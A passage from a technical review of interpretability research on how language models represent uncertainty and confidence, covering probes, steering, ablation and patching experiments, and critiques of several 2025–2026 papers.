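| Magistral Small | 0.523 | 0.626 | 0.676 | 0.683 |

The directions alone matched entropy in Gemma, fell short of it in Qwen and clearly beat it in Magistral. The product did better than either in all three models, so the directions carry some information that average entropy lacks. It improved on entropy by 0.02 in Gemma and Qwen and by almost 0.06 in Magistral.

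A direction made from doubt words might only detect that the model has been writing those words. To check this, the authors tested the direction on the 77% of Gemma's reasoning texts that contained no doubt words. The AUROC was 0.686, about the same as for the full set. The model was not about to write a doubt word either. When the authors converted the state at the marker into a ranking of words, a doubt word appeared in the top 15 in at most 0.1% of cases.

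They also tested whether the model itself represents these categories. For each category, they wrote twelve pairs of prompts that differed only in whether the problem was present. In one pair, a question mentions two vans and then says either "it" or "the morning van" was loaded to three quarters. When they converted the difference of means over the ambiguity pairs into words, "ambiguous" was the second-best match in a vocabulary of 248,320 tokens. Each category's best match was 1.5 to 2 times as close as the best match for random directions. However, the directions for ambiguity, missing information and conflicting evidence had cosines of 0.51 to 0.65 with one another. They therefore share a large component, and a high reading on one is weak evidence that the model is uncertain for that particular reason.

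### Curvature and trajectories

Other researchers have asked whether changes in the residual stream from token to token, or from layer to layer, reveal more about uncertainty than a direction at one layer and one token.

King, Fedorenko and Hosseini (2026), in *Representational Curvature Modulates Behavioral Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, measured how sharply the state turns from one token to the next. If x_k is the state at token k in a given layer, the step to the next token is v_k = x_{k+1} − x_k, and the curvature is the angle between successive steps:

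c_k = arccos( v_{k+1} · v_k / (‖v_{k+1}‖ ‖v_k‖) )

States at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 0) lie on a straight line, so the angle between successive steps is 0 degrees. Moving the third state to (1, 1) makes the angle 90 degrees. The hypothesis is that training straightens the path because a straight path is easier to extrapolate. If so, a bend should accompany an uncertain prediction.

In GPT-2 XL and Pythia-2.8B, curvature averaged over the three preceding angles correlated with next-token entropy, most strongly in the middle layers. The correlation peaked at about 0.15, so curvature accounted for about 2% of the variation in entropy. The correlation also grew during Pythia's training, as the paths became straighter. Curvature has no advantage over the output probabilities as a practical measure of uncertainty, since the entropy can be calculated exactly from them, but it may help explain how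 a model's uncertainty arises. The study did not test whether curvature predicts wrong answers.

In *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories*, Eusebi, Herzog and colleagues (2026) recorded, at the last token of the prompt, what each MLP layer wrote, m_ℓ, and the running total, s_ℓ. From these they computed eleven features per layer, two of which are always equal. One feature is the cosine between m_ℓ and s_{ℓ−1}, which is negative when a layer's write opposes the total from earlier layers. Another is ‖s_ℓ‖ / Σ‖m_k‖, summed up to layer ℓ, which is 1 if all the writes point the same way and close to 0 if they cancel. They trained a logistic regression on every feature at every layer, plus each feature multiplied by the probability of the chosen answer.

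The tests covered nine models with 3 to 72 billion parameters and five sets of 10,000 multiple-choice questions. The trajectory probe had a lower AURC than the output probability in 41 of 45 combinations of model and task. The size of the improvement varied enormously, as these examples show:

| Model and task | Output probability | Trajectory probe | Neural network on all hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|
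| Llama-3.2-3B, general knowledge (MMLU) | 0.505 | 0.287 | 0.296 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, document summaries | 0.422 | 0.211 | 0.130 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, general knowledge (MMLU) | 0.111 | 0.109 | 0.107 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, reading comprehension | 0.038 | 0.039 | 0.036 |

The improvements were largest where the output probability ranked answers badly and close to zero where it already ranked them well. The probe still beat the output probability in 35 of 45 cases when it did not have that probability as an input, so the trajectory itself is informative. On the summaries, a neural network with access to the full hidden states did much better, so the features leave out some useful information. Eusebi and colleagues did not include an ordinary linear probe on one layer, so their results do not show that a trajectory is better than a single direction. They fitted a new probe for each model and task. In preliminary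 tests on tasks left out of the training data, the probe beat the output probability only some of the time.

*MICE for CATs* (Subramani, Eisner and colleagues, 2025) uses intermediate layers to estimate confidence in models that call software tools, where a wrong call can delete a file. The method applies the unembedding matrix to each intermediate layer to get a draft of the call, measures how closely each draft resembles the final version, and trains a classifier on these similarities and the model's raw confidence. For Llama3-8B-Instruct, it reduced a smoothed version of the calibration error from 0.184 to 0.040, but two simpler baselines reached 0.041 and 0.039, so the improvement over raw confidence isn't evidence that the internal features help calibration. The method outperformed the baselines only in deciding whether to make a call. With 1 point for a correct call, 0 for holding back,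 and results averaged over low to high penalties for mistakes, it scored 0.144 points per call, while the baselines scored 0.110 and 0.118.

### What a probe may have learned instead

A probe can often predict errors from the subject of a question alone. In the tests by Braun and colleagues, Gemma 4 answered 89% of the questions in one benchmark correctly and 63% in a harder one. In an equal mixture of the two, a probe that recognised only which benchmark a question came from would have an AUROC of 0.68, close to the scores of many real uncertainty measures. Within either benchmark, its AUROC would be 0.5. Computing the AUROC separately for each subject and averaging the results corrects for this.

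A probe for next-token entropy may have learned the current word and its position in the text. Position is related to entropy because tokens near the start have little context to narrow down what follows. King and colleagues left out the first six tokens of each text. They also fitted one regression on token frequency alone and another on frequency and curvature, and measured how much adding curvature raised the correlation with entropy. The same comparison works for any probe, with position as a further baseline.

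Answer length matters particularly in reasoning models, because they tend to write more when they are wrong. In the same tests of U-Space, the median wrong answer was 1.3 to 4.8 times as long as the median correct one, depending on the benchmark. Counting tokens gave an AUROC of 0.686, compared with 0.678 for semantic entropy with ten samples per question. When Braun and colleagues sorted the answers into ten groups by length and averaged the AUROC within the groups, token counting dropped to 0.524, while semantic entropy lost only 0.018.

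They also changed the length of the reasoning directly. They gave Gemma 4 simple questions, such as what colour snow is, and filled its reasoning with a count from 1 to as high as 20,000, always followed by the same correct answer. Average entropy fell steadily as the count got longer, because the numbers were predictable. The U-Space score changed only a little, since it comes from one token.

A probe can also have access to information it shouldn't use. GLM-4.7-Flash, one of two further models that Sarfati and colleagues tested, often drafts its answer while it is still reasoning, so a probe applied just before the final answer may already have access to that answer. On all the test answers, the probe had an AUROC of 0.768, compared with 0.669 for the stated probability. On the 423 usable answers without a draft, the probe's lead was 0.055, with a 95% interval from −0.006 to 0.111, so its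 lead in ranking could be zero for this model. For the larger GLM-4.5-Air, the probe's lead in a similar check was 0.110, which was clearly above zero.

The standard control against overfitting is to shuffle the training labels, train a new probe in the same way, and check that its AUROC on the test set is near 0.5. Sarfati and colleagues found this for their probes. A higher score would suggest a fault in the procedure, such as test examples among the training data. But the control can't show whether the original probe relies on topic or length. If the original probe had learned only the length of the answers, the new probe would still score near 0.5, because shuffling also breaks the link between length and correctness.

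A probe should also beat the confidence estimates available from the model's output without any training. Sarfati and colleagues tested this on mathematics with probes that read a single token just before the final answer. They trained the probes on one collection of problems and tested them on 580 answers to problems from other competitions. For Qwen3-8B, the probe's AUROC was 0.894, compared with 0.752 for a confidence score from the token probabilities. In a version of the model with extra calibration training, the gap was smaller, at 0.929 to 0.865, and a corrected version of the stated confidence had a lower calibration error than the probe, 0.125 compared with 0.143. A probe's advantage therefore depends on how good the confidence estimates from the output already are.

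Testing on another dataset is the most demanding check, and many probes fail it. Braun and colleagues trained several kinds on 256 graded answers from one benchmark and applied them unchanged to the other three. One was a logistic regression modelled on that of Kossen and colleagues, though trained on correctness instead of semantic entropy. Without any control for length, the average AUROC values were:

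| Model | Logistic regression, same benchmark | Logistic regression, other benchmarks | Difference of means, other benchmarks | U-Space × entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 0.810 | 0.649 | 0.731 | 0.732 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.792 | 0.659 | 0.687 | 0.743 |
| Magistral Small | 0.754 | 0.616 | 0.686 | 0.657 |

On new benchmarks, scores fell by 0.13 to 0.16 for logistic regression and by 0.10 to 0.22 for two kinds of neural-network probe. The difference of means lost at most about 0.04 and overtook logistic regression in all three models. This would fit the regressions having used correlations that held only in their own training questions, as in the example with two entries, but the experiment did not test this explanation. The probe scores come from a single run, and the regressions might have transferred better with more training data.

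Some of the transferred probes did worse than guessing. In Magistral, the logistic regression trained on trivia scored 0.42 on olympiad mathematics, so it tended to give wrong answers higher confidence than correct ones. This failure could not have been predicted from its score of 0.69 on trivia.

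## Testing whether a model uses a direction

A probe can work on new questions even if the model doesn't use the information the probe detects. Testing whether the model uses it requires changing the activation while the model runs and checking how the output changes. The three main ways to do this are steering, projection removal and activation patching.

### Three interventions

As formulas, steering a state h along a direction u with strength α is

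h′ = h + αu

and projection removal is

h′ = h − (u · h)u

For u = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (5, 10), the projection is 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 10 = 11, so removing the direction leaves (5, 10) − 11 × (0.6, 0.8) = (−1.6, 1.2). This deletes everything that all earlier components have written along u, whereas ablating a neuron stops only that neuron from writing.

In this example, almost all of h lies along u, so removal cuts the length of the state from 11.2 to 2. Later layers may never have received such a state in training. A gentler option, as in mean ablation, is to set the projection to its average over ordinary text, which removes only the difference along u between this input and a typical one. If that average is 9, the new state is (5, 10) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.8, 8.4), with a length of 9.2.

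Activation patching takes the replacement from a second run of the model on a different prompt. The simplest version overwrites the whole state at one layer and token. To test a single direction, one copies only the projection:

h′ = h + (u · h_source − u · h)u

If the state in the second run is (7, 1), its projection is 5, and the patched state is (5, 10) − 6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.4, 5.2).

The prompt that supplies the activations determines what a patch tests. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" shows where the model processes the landmark, while patching from an Italian translation of the original prompt shows where it processes language. To study uncertainty, one could pair a question the model can answer with one it can't.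 But two such questions usually have different answers, so a patch might change the output by carrying over part of an answer.

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) reports that different ways of corrupting the prompt and measuring the effect can lead to different conclusions about the same model.

### Sufficiency and necessity

Steering tests whether a change along a direction is sufficient for a behaviour, meaning that the change alone produces it. Removing the direction tests whether it is necessary, meaning that the behaviour fails without the usual value along it. Patching can test either, depending on which run supplies the activation.

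| Intervention | What a positive result supports | Other possible explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Steering | Sufficiency | The vector's length, or a pathway that is dormant on ordinary inputs |
| Projection removal | Necessity | Damage to other computations that share the direction, or an unnatural state |
| Patching into a run without the behaviour | Sufficiency | The two prompts differ in more than uncertainty |
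| Patching into a run with the behaviour | Necessity | The two prompts differ in more than uncertainty |

A negative result is also hard to interpret. Suppose a model hedges only when a name is unfamiliar and the prompt contains no supporting text. Raising the unfamiliarity signal on a prompt with supporting text then has no effect, even though the model uses that signal. If either condition were enough to make the model hedge, removing one signal would have no effect on prompts where both conditions hold. Heimersheim and Nanda analyse these cases as AND and OR circuits. In an AND circuit, testing the parts one at a time for necessity finds all of them, while testing for sufficiency misses some. The reverse is true in an OR circuit.

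Real models contain OR-like redundancy. When researchers disable an attention head, other heads may partly replace its effect. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case in which other heads restored about 70% of the lost effect, so ablating the head would have shown only about 30% of its normal contribution.

### Strength, layer and general damage

Adding a vector along the direction may have no effect if the vector is too short or break the model if it is too long. Any sufficiently long vector can also change the model's confidence through the final normalisation, as entropy neurons do. A vector at right angles to the final state and half as long multiplies the existing logits by 0.89, even if it is unrelated to uncertainty. This may reduce an overconfident model's calibration error while leaving most of its top answers unchanged. A random vector would have this effect too, along with some noise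 in the logits, because in thousands of dimensions it is almost always nearly at right angles to the state.

Intervening at the wrong layer can hide a real effect. Intervening too late misses the components that have already read the direction, while removing a direction too early can let later layers write the information back. The layer where a probe scores best is only a first guess at where to intervene, since information may remain readable long after the model has used it.

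Damage to a model's general ability can look like better calibration. A model so damaged that it guesses among four options, with 25% confidence in each, is perfectly calibrated. A fall in calibration error therefore means little unless accuracy stays stable. Even if accuracy on multiple-choice questions is stable, the model may have become worse at other tasks, such as writing coherent text.

Zeroing activations risks the same damage. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score other models' answers, uses it only when no contrasting pair of inputs is available.

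### A calibration direction in the last layers

Entropy neurons adjust confidence at the end of the model. Joshi, Ahmad and Modi (2025), in *Calibration Across Layers*, asked whether earlier layers also regulate it. They gave four models multiple-choice questions from MMLU, which covers 57 subjects, and used the logit lens to read a prediction from every layer, applying the final normalisation and the unembedding matrix to the intermediate state. At each layer they measured accuracy, expected calibration error (ECE) and maximum calibration error, which is the gap between confidence and accuracy in the worst bin.

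In Phi-2, a Microsoft model with layers numbered 0 to 31, accuracy stays near the chance level of 25% until about layer 22 and levels off by layer 25 or 26. The calibration error then rises until about layer 28 and falls again over the last few layers, with little change in accuracy. Joshi and colleagues call this fall a confidence correction phase. In their account, the model settles on an answer, becomes overconfident in it and then reduces its confidence. The other models have a similar rise and fall, although their accuracy levels off at different points:

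| Model | Accuracy starts to rise | Accuracy levels off | Calibration error rises | Calibration error falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 22 | 25–26 | 26–28 | 29–31 |
| Llama-3-8B | 15 | 17 | 25–28 | 28–31 |
| Mistral-7B | 16–17 | 24 | 24–28 | 28–31 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 24 | 27 | 25–27 | 28–31 |

The pattern was less clear on four other datasets, which covered grammar, cause and effect, film reviews and common misconceptions. Phi-2's accuracy rose more gradually on these, so changes in calibration were hard to separate from changes in accuracy.

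To find a direction behind the correction in Phi-2, the authors averaged the directions in which the last three layers move the state:

ĉ = (c₂₉ + c₃₀ + c₃₁) / 3, where c_i = (A_i − A_{i−1}) / ‖A_i − A_{i−1}‖

Here A_i is the residual stream after layer i. The formula does not isolate confidence. The last layers also do other work, such as determining which tokens can come next, and ĉ includes whatever all three have in common. An appendix describes the method differently, as linear probes aligned with calibration error, so it is not entirely clear how the direction was obtained.

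They then added ηĉ, with η positive, to Phi-2's residual stream at selected layers from 22 onwards. This reduced both calibration errors without lowering accuracy. The direction came from the humanities questions in MMLU, but adding it also improved calibration on the other subject groups and on TruthfulQA, a dataset of common misconceptions. When they tried to extract and apply similar directions in Mistral-7B, LLaMA2 7B and Llama-3-8B, calibration did not consistently improve. All four models have a correction phase, so the phase does not depend on a direction that this method can find.

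Even for Phi-2, the evidence that the model uses ĉ is weak. The paper presents the improvements as plotted curves and does not compare ĉ with random directions, although a random vector of the same length might also have lowered the model's confidence through normalisation. The experiment also tests only sufficiency. To test necessity, one could cancel what layers 29 to 31 write along ĉ and check whether the final output becomes overconfident again. Joshi and colleagues claim a significant improvement in their abstract, but in the body they write that the result weakly suggests a calibration subspace.

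They also tested the role of the effective null space by discarding the smallest 5%, 10% or 15% of the unembedding matrix's singular values. Accuracy hardly changed, and the calibration errors rose in some cases and fell in others. They concluded that the null space plays a small supporting role. However, this test would miss the main effect of entropy neurons, which act through the normalisation before the unembedding matrix.

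### Do uncertain answers take a different course?

If a model processes uncertain questions differently, it might settle on an answer in later layers. Kim, Yoo and Oh (2025) tested this in *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics*, using five models and 11 multiple-choice datasets (12 according to the conference abstract). They treated wrong answers as uncertain and tracked the probability of the model's final answer across layers.

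The curves for right and wrong answers were strikingly similar, with sharp rises at the same layers. After the rise, the probability of the chosen option was consistently lower for wrong answers, but the two curves did not clearly diverge. The authors also recorded the layer after which the top option no longer changed. Wrong answers tended to settle slightly later. Of the 85 correlations in the paper's table, 81 are positive, but 58 of those 85 are below 0.3. (The text gives somewhat different shares, 97% positive and 80% below 0.3.)

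Kim and colleagues suggest that more capable models may adapt more to uncertainty. Within a model, the delay for wrong answers tended to be longer on datasets where the model did well. This trend was statistically significant in only two of the five models, and the larger models did not have it, so the suggestion remains speculative.

The finding does not conflict with a correction phase. Joshi and colleagues compared average confidence with average accuracy at each layer, whereas Kim and colleagues compared right answers with wrong ones. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time and has a confidence of 0.90 on its right answers and 0.80 on its wrong ones. Its average confidence is then 0.87, which is 0.17 above its accuracy. If the last layers lower every confidence by 0.17, the average matches the accuracy, but the curves for right and wrong answers stay parallel, 0.10 apart. The model is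 better calibrated on average, but its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones no better than before.

The studies also used different methods to read the layers. The logit lens applies the model's final matrix to intermediate states, although the matrix was trained only on final-layer states, so part of the overconfidence around layer 28 could come from this mismatch. Kim and colleagues used the Tuned Lens, which learns a separate translation for each layer to reproduce the model's final prediction. That training could hide a correction made in the last layers. Both studies included Llama-3-8B and MMLU, so applying both lenses to that model and dataset would test these possibilities directly.

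### Errors that steering did not correct

A model's errors on questions it usually gets right seem like good candidates for steering, since the model evidently has the knowledge. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (Liu, 2026) studied such errors in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Liu sampled ten answers with step-by-step reasoning to each of 10,178 medical exam questions. A wrong answer counted as "overthinking" if it was longer than 200 tokens and at least six of the ten answers to that question were right. The length condition hardly matters, because more than 99% of all wrong answers are that long.

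A linear probe at the last token of the answer distinguished overthinking from other errors with 71.6% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.672. This is a modest result, since always guessing "other error" would be right 66.7% of the time. The abstract describes the 71.6% as balanced accuracy, which gives both classes equal weight, but the main text reports a balanced accuracy of 62.3%. Overthinking errors were easier to tell from correct answers, with 81.5% accuracy at layer 17.

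To steer the model, Liu subtracted the average state for overthinking errors from the average state for correct answers and scaled the difference to length 1. Liu then added a multiple of this vector to the state while the model wrote. At a typical strength, the added vector was about 17% as long as the state. Liu also tried steering with the probe's weights, with vectors taken from the end of the prompt, with subspaces of up to five dimensions, and at several layers at once.

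None of the 29 configurations reliably improved accuracy on the 1,273 test questions. In the main one, accuracy changed by −0.2 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −2.8 to +2.4. Nine configurations in Qwen2.5-7B also failed to improve accuracy reliably. The effect depended on strength. With one direction, accuracy rose 1.5 points at a lower strength, which was within the noise, and fell 3.8 points at a higher one.

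In three conditions that Liu examined more closely, steering changed 38 to 56% of the answers but did not improve them, and the answers shifted towards one option letter. Most of the overthinking direction also lies along a more general direction that separates correct answers from all kinds of error. Steering every question along that shared direction lowered the score by 12.1 points.

As a positive control, Liu used the same code to steer refusals on 50 borderline requests. The model normally refused 4 of them, and steering it towards refusal raised this to as many as 9. Steering it away from refusal had no clear effect. The code can therefore change behaviour, but the control used layers 26 to 28 and strengths of 2 to 6, whereas most of the medical experiments used layers around 16 and strengths of up to 3. The control therefore doesn't show whether the medical settings were suitable.

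Liu then removed the overthinking direction at layer 16. Accuracy on the full test set fell by 3.6 points, because removal corrected 131 answers and spoiled 177. To check whether removing any direction would do the same, Liu repeated the experiment with ten random directions on a subset of 300 questions:

| Direction removed (300 questions) | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Overthinking direction | −3.9 |
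| Worst of ten random directions | −2.0 |
| Average of ten random directions | +0.3 |
| Best of ten random directions | +3.3 |

Liu considers two explanations of this result equally consistent with the data. The model may use the overthinking direction itself to reason correctly, or it may use other computations that share space with the direction and are damaged when the error signal is deleted. Deleting a version of the direction adjusted for the variation within each group caused a smaller loss, 2.1 points rather than 3.6, which would fit the second explanation. But the 2.1-point loss was not statistically significant, and the difference between the two losses is too small to show which explanation is right.

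The random control is useful, but weaker than it looks. If the overthinking direction were no different from the ten random ones, it would come last of the eleven about 9% of the time. The paper reports a probability below 2%, which depends on treating the ten random results as a good estimate of the whole distribution. Removing the random directions probably also deleted much less of the state. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a state's component along a random direction is typically only about 1/64 of the state's length. The component along a direction built from averages of real activations can be far larger, so removing that direction might do more harm simply because it deletes more.

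Liu did slightly better with a more flexible intervention, a small neural network trained to move the states of overthinking errors towards the average state for correct answers while leaving correct states mostly unchanged. Inserted at layer 16, the network raised accuracy from 66.8% to 69.7%, correcting 140 answers and making 104 correct answers wrong. The improvement was statistically significant (p = 0.025), but it comes from a single comparison, and the unmodified model's accuracy ranged from 64.0% to 67.4% between runs. If the gain holds up, the limitation was adding the same vector to every state rather than the information itself.

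Reading the model's internal state was more useful than changing it. A separate probe for correctness at layer 21 had an AUROC of 0.610 on the test questions, compared with 0.569 for the best of five output-based measures. When the model answered only the 60% of questions with the highest probe scores, its accuracy was 5.5 points higher.

### Correcting the output instead of the state

*Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* (Miao, Cho and Ungar, 2026) reports that steering with a correctness probe improves both accuracy and calibration. CORAL does not write to the residual stream, so this finding need not contradict Liu's results.

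For each option j in a multiple-choice question, CORAL runs the model on the question followed by that option and averages the state over the option's tokens. A small neural network then predicts how far the model's probability p_j is from its ideal value. The target is 1 − p_j for the correct option and −p_j for a wrong one. CORAL shifts the predictions so that they sum to zero, which gives r̃_j, and corrects the probabilities:

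p′_j = max(p_j + γ r̃_j, 0) / Σ_k max(p_k + γ r̃_k, 0)

The paper describes γ as controlling the size of activation shifts, but in the formula γ scales a correction to the probabilities, which leaves the model's own computation unchanged. Suppose the model gives three options probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the predictions are −0.15, +0.20 and −0.05, and γ is 1. Adding the predictions gives corrected probabilities of 0.35, 0.50 and 0.15, so the second option overtakes the first.

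Accuracy improved in all three models, each with about 7 billion parameters. The table gives it in per cent, before and after the correction:

| Model | General knowledge (MMLU) | Reading comprehension (RACE) | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 61.3 → 64.2 | 61.4 → 74.9 | 73.7 → 74.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 73.2 → 74.2 | 58.4 → 71.0 | 84.7 → 85.0 |
| DeepSeek-7B-Chat | 50.8 → 54.0 | 55.7 → 73.1 | 70.5 → 72.2 |

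The improvements were large on RACE and small elsewhere. The change in calibration also varied, with Mistral's ECE falling from 0.185 to 0.033 on MMLU but only from 0.032 to 0.031 on RACE. A probe trained on RACE and CommonsenseQA also helped on four other benchmarks. On one set of science questions, for example, it raised Mistral's accuracy from 61.9% to 73.5%.

These results are useful for improving multiple-choice answers, but they are weak evidence of what the model uses. The network was trained on 8,000 or more labelled questions and receives the state for every option, so it may have learned to answer the questions itself using the model's features. Liu's steering had a harder task, because the added vector had to pass through the rest of the model and improve hundreds of tokens of reasoning. The closest counterpart to CORAL in Liu's study is the probe used to select which questions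 to answer, which also helped.

Miao and colleagues also intervened on the state itself, with much less success. They deleted 300 sparse-autoencoder features one at a time, which changed expected calibration error (ECE) by about 0.0001 on average. Steering with 128 features that had seemed beneficial lowered accuracy by 0.12 points and slightly worsened calibration.

Miao and colleagues conclude that the correctness signal is not low-dimensional. In one test, they predicted the same target from the directions along which the activations vary most, and the predictions kept improving up to 100 directions. This shows that the signal is not confined to the few directions with the most variation. But a linear regression on 100 directions combines them into one, so a single direction could still be enough to read the signal. They also report that linear probes performed about as well as larger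 networks. Neither result is evidence for or against a single direction that the model itself uses, which is what Joshi and colleagues were looking for in Phi-2.

### A checklist of controls

- Choose the direction, layer and strength on one set of questions and measure the effect on another.
- Compare the direction with at least 19 random ones, so that coming last by chance has a probability of no more than 5%. Match them in length for steering, and in how much of the state they delete for removal.
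- Include a direction for something else that the model represents, such as the topic of the question. Random directions may be harmless only because the model stores little along them.
- Steer in both directions and at several strengths. If a push either way lowers confidence, the cause may be the length of the vector.
- Check whether a single fitted sampling temperature improves calibration just as much. If it does, the improvement is not evidence for a special direction.
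- Report accuracy, the share of answers that changed and the loss on ordinary text along with the calibration error.
- When steering fails, repeat it at the same layer and strength with a direction that is known to work.
- Test removal as well as steering, using average values or values from another prompt in place of zero.

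## Finding the direction behind the confidence a model states

When someone asks a chat model how sure it is, the number it gives could come from the same internal signal as the token probabilities, from a separate estimate of whether the answer is right, or from little more than a tendency to write "95%". Interventions help distinguish these possibilities because a different part of the residual stream would control the number in each case.

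### Where Gemma 3 forms its report

In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) investigated where and when a model works out the confidence it states. They ran most of their experiments on Gemma 3 27B, which has 62 layers. They all work for Google DeepMind, which leads Gemma's development, and they disclose this as a conflict of interest.

The prompt contains a trivia question, the answer the model gave earlier, and a line break, followed by an instruction to pick one of ten phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", each covering a tenth of the probability scale. The prompt ends with a colon, and the model writes its phrase next. Gemma answered 77.4% of the questions correctly, and its ratings separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.71.

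The model cannot attend to later tokens, so at the line break it has processed the question and the answer but not the request for a rating. Steering there should change the rating if the model has already evaluated the answer and stored the result. If it works out its confidence only when asked, the state at the line break should hold no confidence signal to steer.

To build a steering vector, the authors took the average state over the 25 trials with the highest ratings and subtracted the average over the 25 with the lowest. They used only questions that the model had answered correctly, so the vector does not simply separate right answers from wrong ones. They built vectors for different layers and token positions and scaled them to 6% or 15% of the length of the residual stream. Without steering, the average rating on the 200 test questions was 0.55. Adding the vector raised the rating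 and subtracting it lowered the rating, but only at some positions:

| Position | Effect of steering on the rating |
|---|---|
| Colon just before the answer | None |
| First token of the answer | None |
| Last token of the answer | Clear |
| Line break after the answer | Clear, strongest at layers 21–25 |
| Token after the line break | None |
| Final colon, where the model reports | Clear, strongest at layers 30–35 |

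The effect appears at the line break about ten layers before it appears at the final colon, as one would expect if the model stores an evaluation and retrieves it later. Three further interventions at the line break support this reading:

- **Patching:** The authors replaced the embeddings of the answer tokens with averages, which drove the ratings down to the lowest class. Restoring the original state at the line break in layer 25 recovered 24.3% of the lost confidence. Restoring the next token's state recovered nothing.
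- **Mean ablation:** Replacing the state at the line break with an average partly disrupted the ratings, again most strongly at layer 25.
- **Swapping:** The authors replaced the state at the line break with the state from a different question. A state from a low-rated trial lowered the rating of a high-rated answer, and the reverse swap raised it. Both changes were larger than in swaps between trials with similar ratings.

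Swaps between similarly rated trials also carry over part of another answer, so the extra effect of swaps between high-rated and low-rated trials must come from something that differs between the two groups. That difference could still be the difficulty of the question rather than confidence in the answer.

Another experiment traced the route between the two positions by blocking attention between chosen tokens, using a shorter prompt that asks for a digit from 0 to 9. Blocking attention from the final colon to the line break changed up to 21% of the ratings, with the peak at layers 30 to 36. Blocking attention from the colon to the question and answer changed about 10%, no more than blocking attention to an irrelevant token. Blocking attention from the line break to the answer changed about 20%, with an earlier peak at layers 22 to 28.

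Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model does not compute its confidence on demand. The evidence is strong that the final colon does not evaluate the answer, but weaker that the instruction tokens between the answer and the colon do not. The original prompt has more than a hundred of these tokens, and they can also attend to the answer. Blocking all later tokens from attending to the answer changed 70% of the ratings in that prompt. When only the line break could still attend to it, 40% of the ratings changed, so a good deal of information seems to reach the report by other routes. Kumaran and colleagues therefore describe stored evaluation as the dominant pathway but not the only one.

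The paper also describes the evaluation as automatic. However, the prompt begins by introducing a question and the model's earlier answer, which may encourage the model to evaluate that answer. The experiments show that Gemma starts evaluating before it reads the request for a rating, but not that it evaluates every answer it writes in an ordinary conversation.

### How much the token probabilities explain

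Six summaries of the answer's log-probabilities together explained 10% of the variance in stated confidence. The summaries were the mean, minimum, maximum and variance over the answer's tokens, and the values for the first and last tokens. If stated confidence were a readout of token probabilities, these summaries should have predicted it well.

They then added the activations at the line break to the same regression. R² is the share of variance that a prediction explains, here on trials left out of the fitting, and the part unique to the activations is

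R²_unique = R²_both − R²_log-probabilities

R²_unique peaked at 0.38 at layer 40, so the regression with both kinds of input must have explained about 0.48 of the variance.

Elsewhere, the paper reports an R² of about 0.75 for predicting stated confidence from the activations at the line break. It does not reconcile this with the 0.38, but the two figures measure different things. The 0.75 includes predictive information that the activations share with the log-probabilities, while the 0.38 counts only what the activations add to them.

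That accounts for at most 0.10 of the difference. Most of the rest probably comes from using different penalties in the ridge regression. The authors fixed the penalty at 1.0 to get the 0.38, which is weak for 3,000 trials and more than 5,000 dimensions, so the regression probably overfitted. They got the 0.75 with the penalty that worked best at the colon before the answer. If the activations can explain 0.75, their unique share would be at least 0.65, so the 0.38 is probably an underestimate.

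The colon before the answer provides another test, because the model computes the probabilities of the first answer token from the final state at that position. Steering, patching and mean ablation there had no effect on the rating, and the state predicted stated confidence with an R² of only about 0.2. The rating therefore does not seem to depend on the signal that selects the first token. This test does not cover the whole answer, because the probabilities of later tokens come from other positions.

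The paper describes the stored signal as a richer evaluation of how well the answer fits the question. The signal is clearly different from the token probabilities, but "richer" suggests that it is also more informative about correctness, and the model's stated confidence is not. The mean log-probability of the answer predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.75, slightly better than the 0.71 for stated confidence. Some of the variance that the activations explain may therefore be bias. Some may also depend on the prompt, since ratings of the same answers in two differently arranged prompts shared only about 40% of their variance.

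### From confidence to declining a question

People can notice a mistake after committing to an answer because they evaluate the decision separately. If confidence were only a readout of the signal that produced the answer, it would be hard to use it to detect that the answer was wrong. Kumaran and colleagues mention their follow-up work on how models detect and correct errors, which suggests that the signal stored just after the answer plays a role in this.

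In another follow-up, *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested whether models use confidence to decide when to decline a question. They gave four models 1,000 factual questions with four options, then repeated the questions with a fifth option to abstain. GPT-4o's probability for its chosen answer in the first round predicted abstention in the second about ten times as strongly as question difficulty did. The model was equally likely to answer or abstain when that probability, corrected for overconfidence, was about 77%.

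Stated confidence also predicted abstention in all four models after accounting for the token probabilities, although it was worse than they were at separating right answers from wrong ones. This suggests that stated confidence reflects something relevant to behaviour that the token probabilities do not fully capture.

Steering also changed how often Gemma 3 27B abstained. The abstention rate fell from 66.5% with the strongest push towards low confidence to 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence. Accuracy on the questions the model answered fell from 59.2% to 53.7%.

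The steering vector, however, comes from ranking trials by the gap between the probability of the best answer and the probability of abstaining, not by stated confidence. It contrasts 25 trials that have a large gap with 25 that have a small one. Such a vector partly encodes the choice to abstain, so it is not surprising that steering with it changes that choice.

The same problem affects their analysis of how the steering works. They attribute 67.1% of the effect to shifts in confidence from abstention towards the answer options and 26.2% to a change in the model's decision rule. But the software always picks the most probable option, so Gemma abstains exactly when abstention is more probable than any answer. The shift in confidence is therefore a change in the same probabilities that determine whether Gemma abstains. The experiment shows that a vector can control abstention, but it is weak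 evidence that confidence and the decision to abstain are separate stages inside the model.

### Doubt in the wording of an answer

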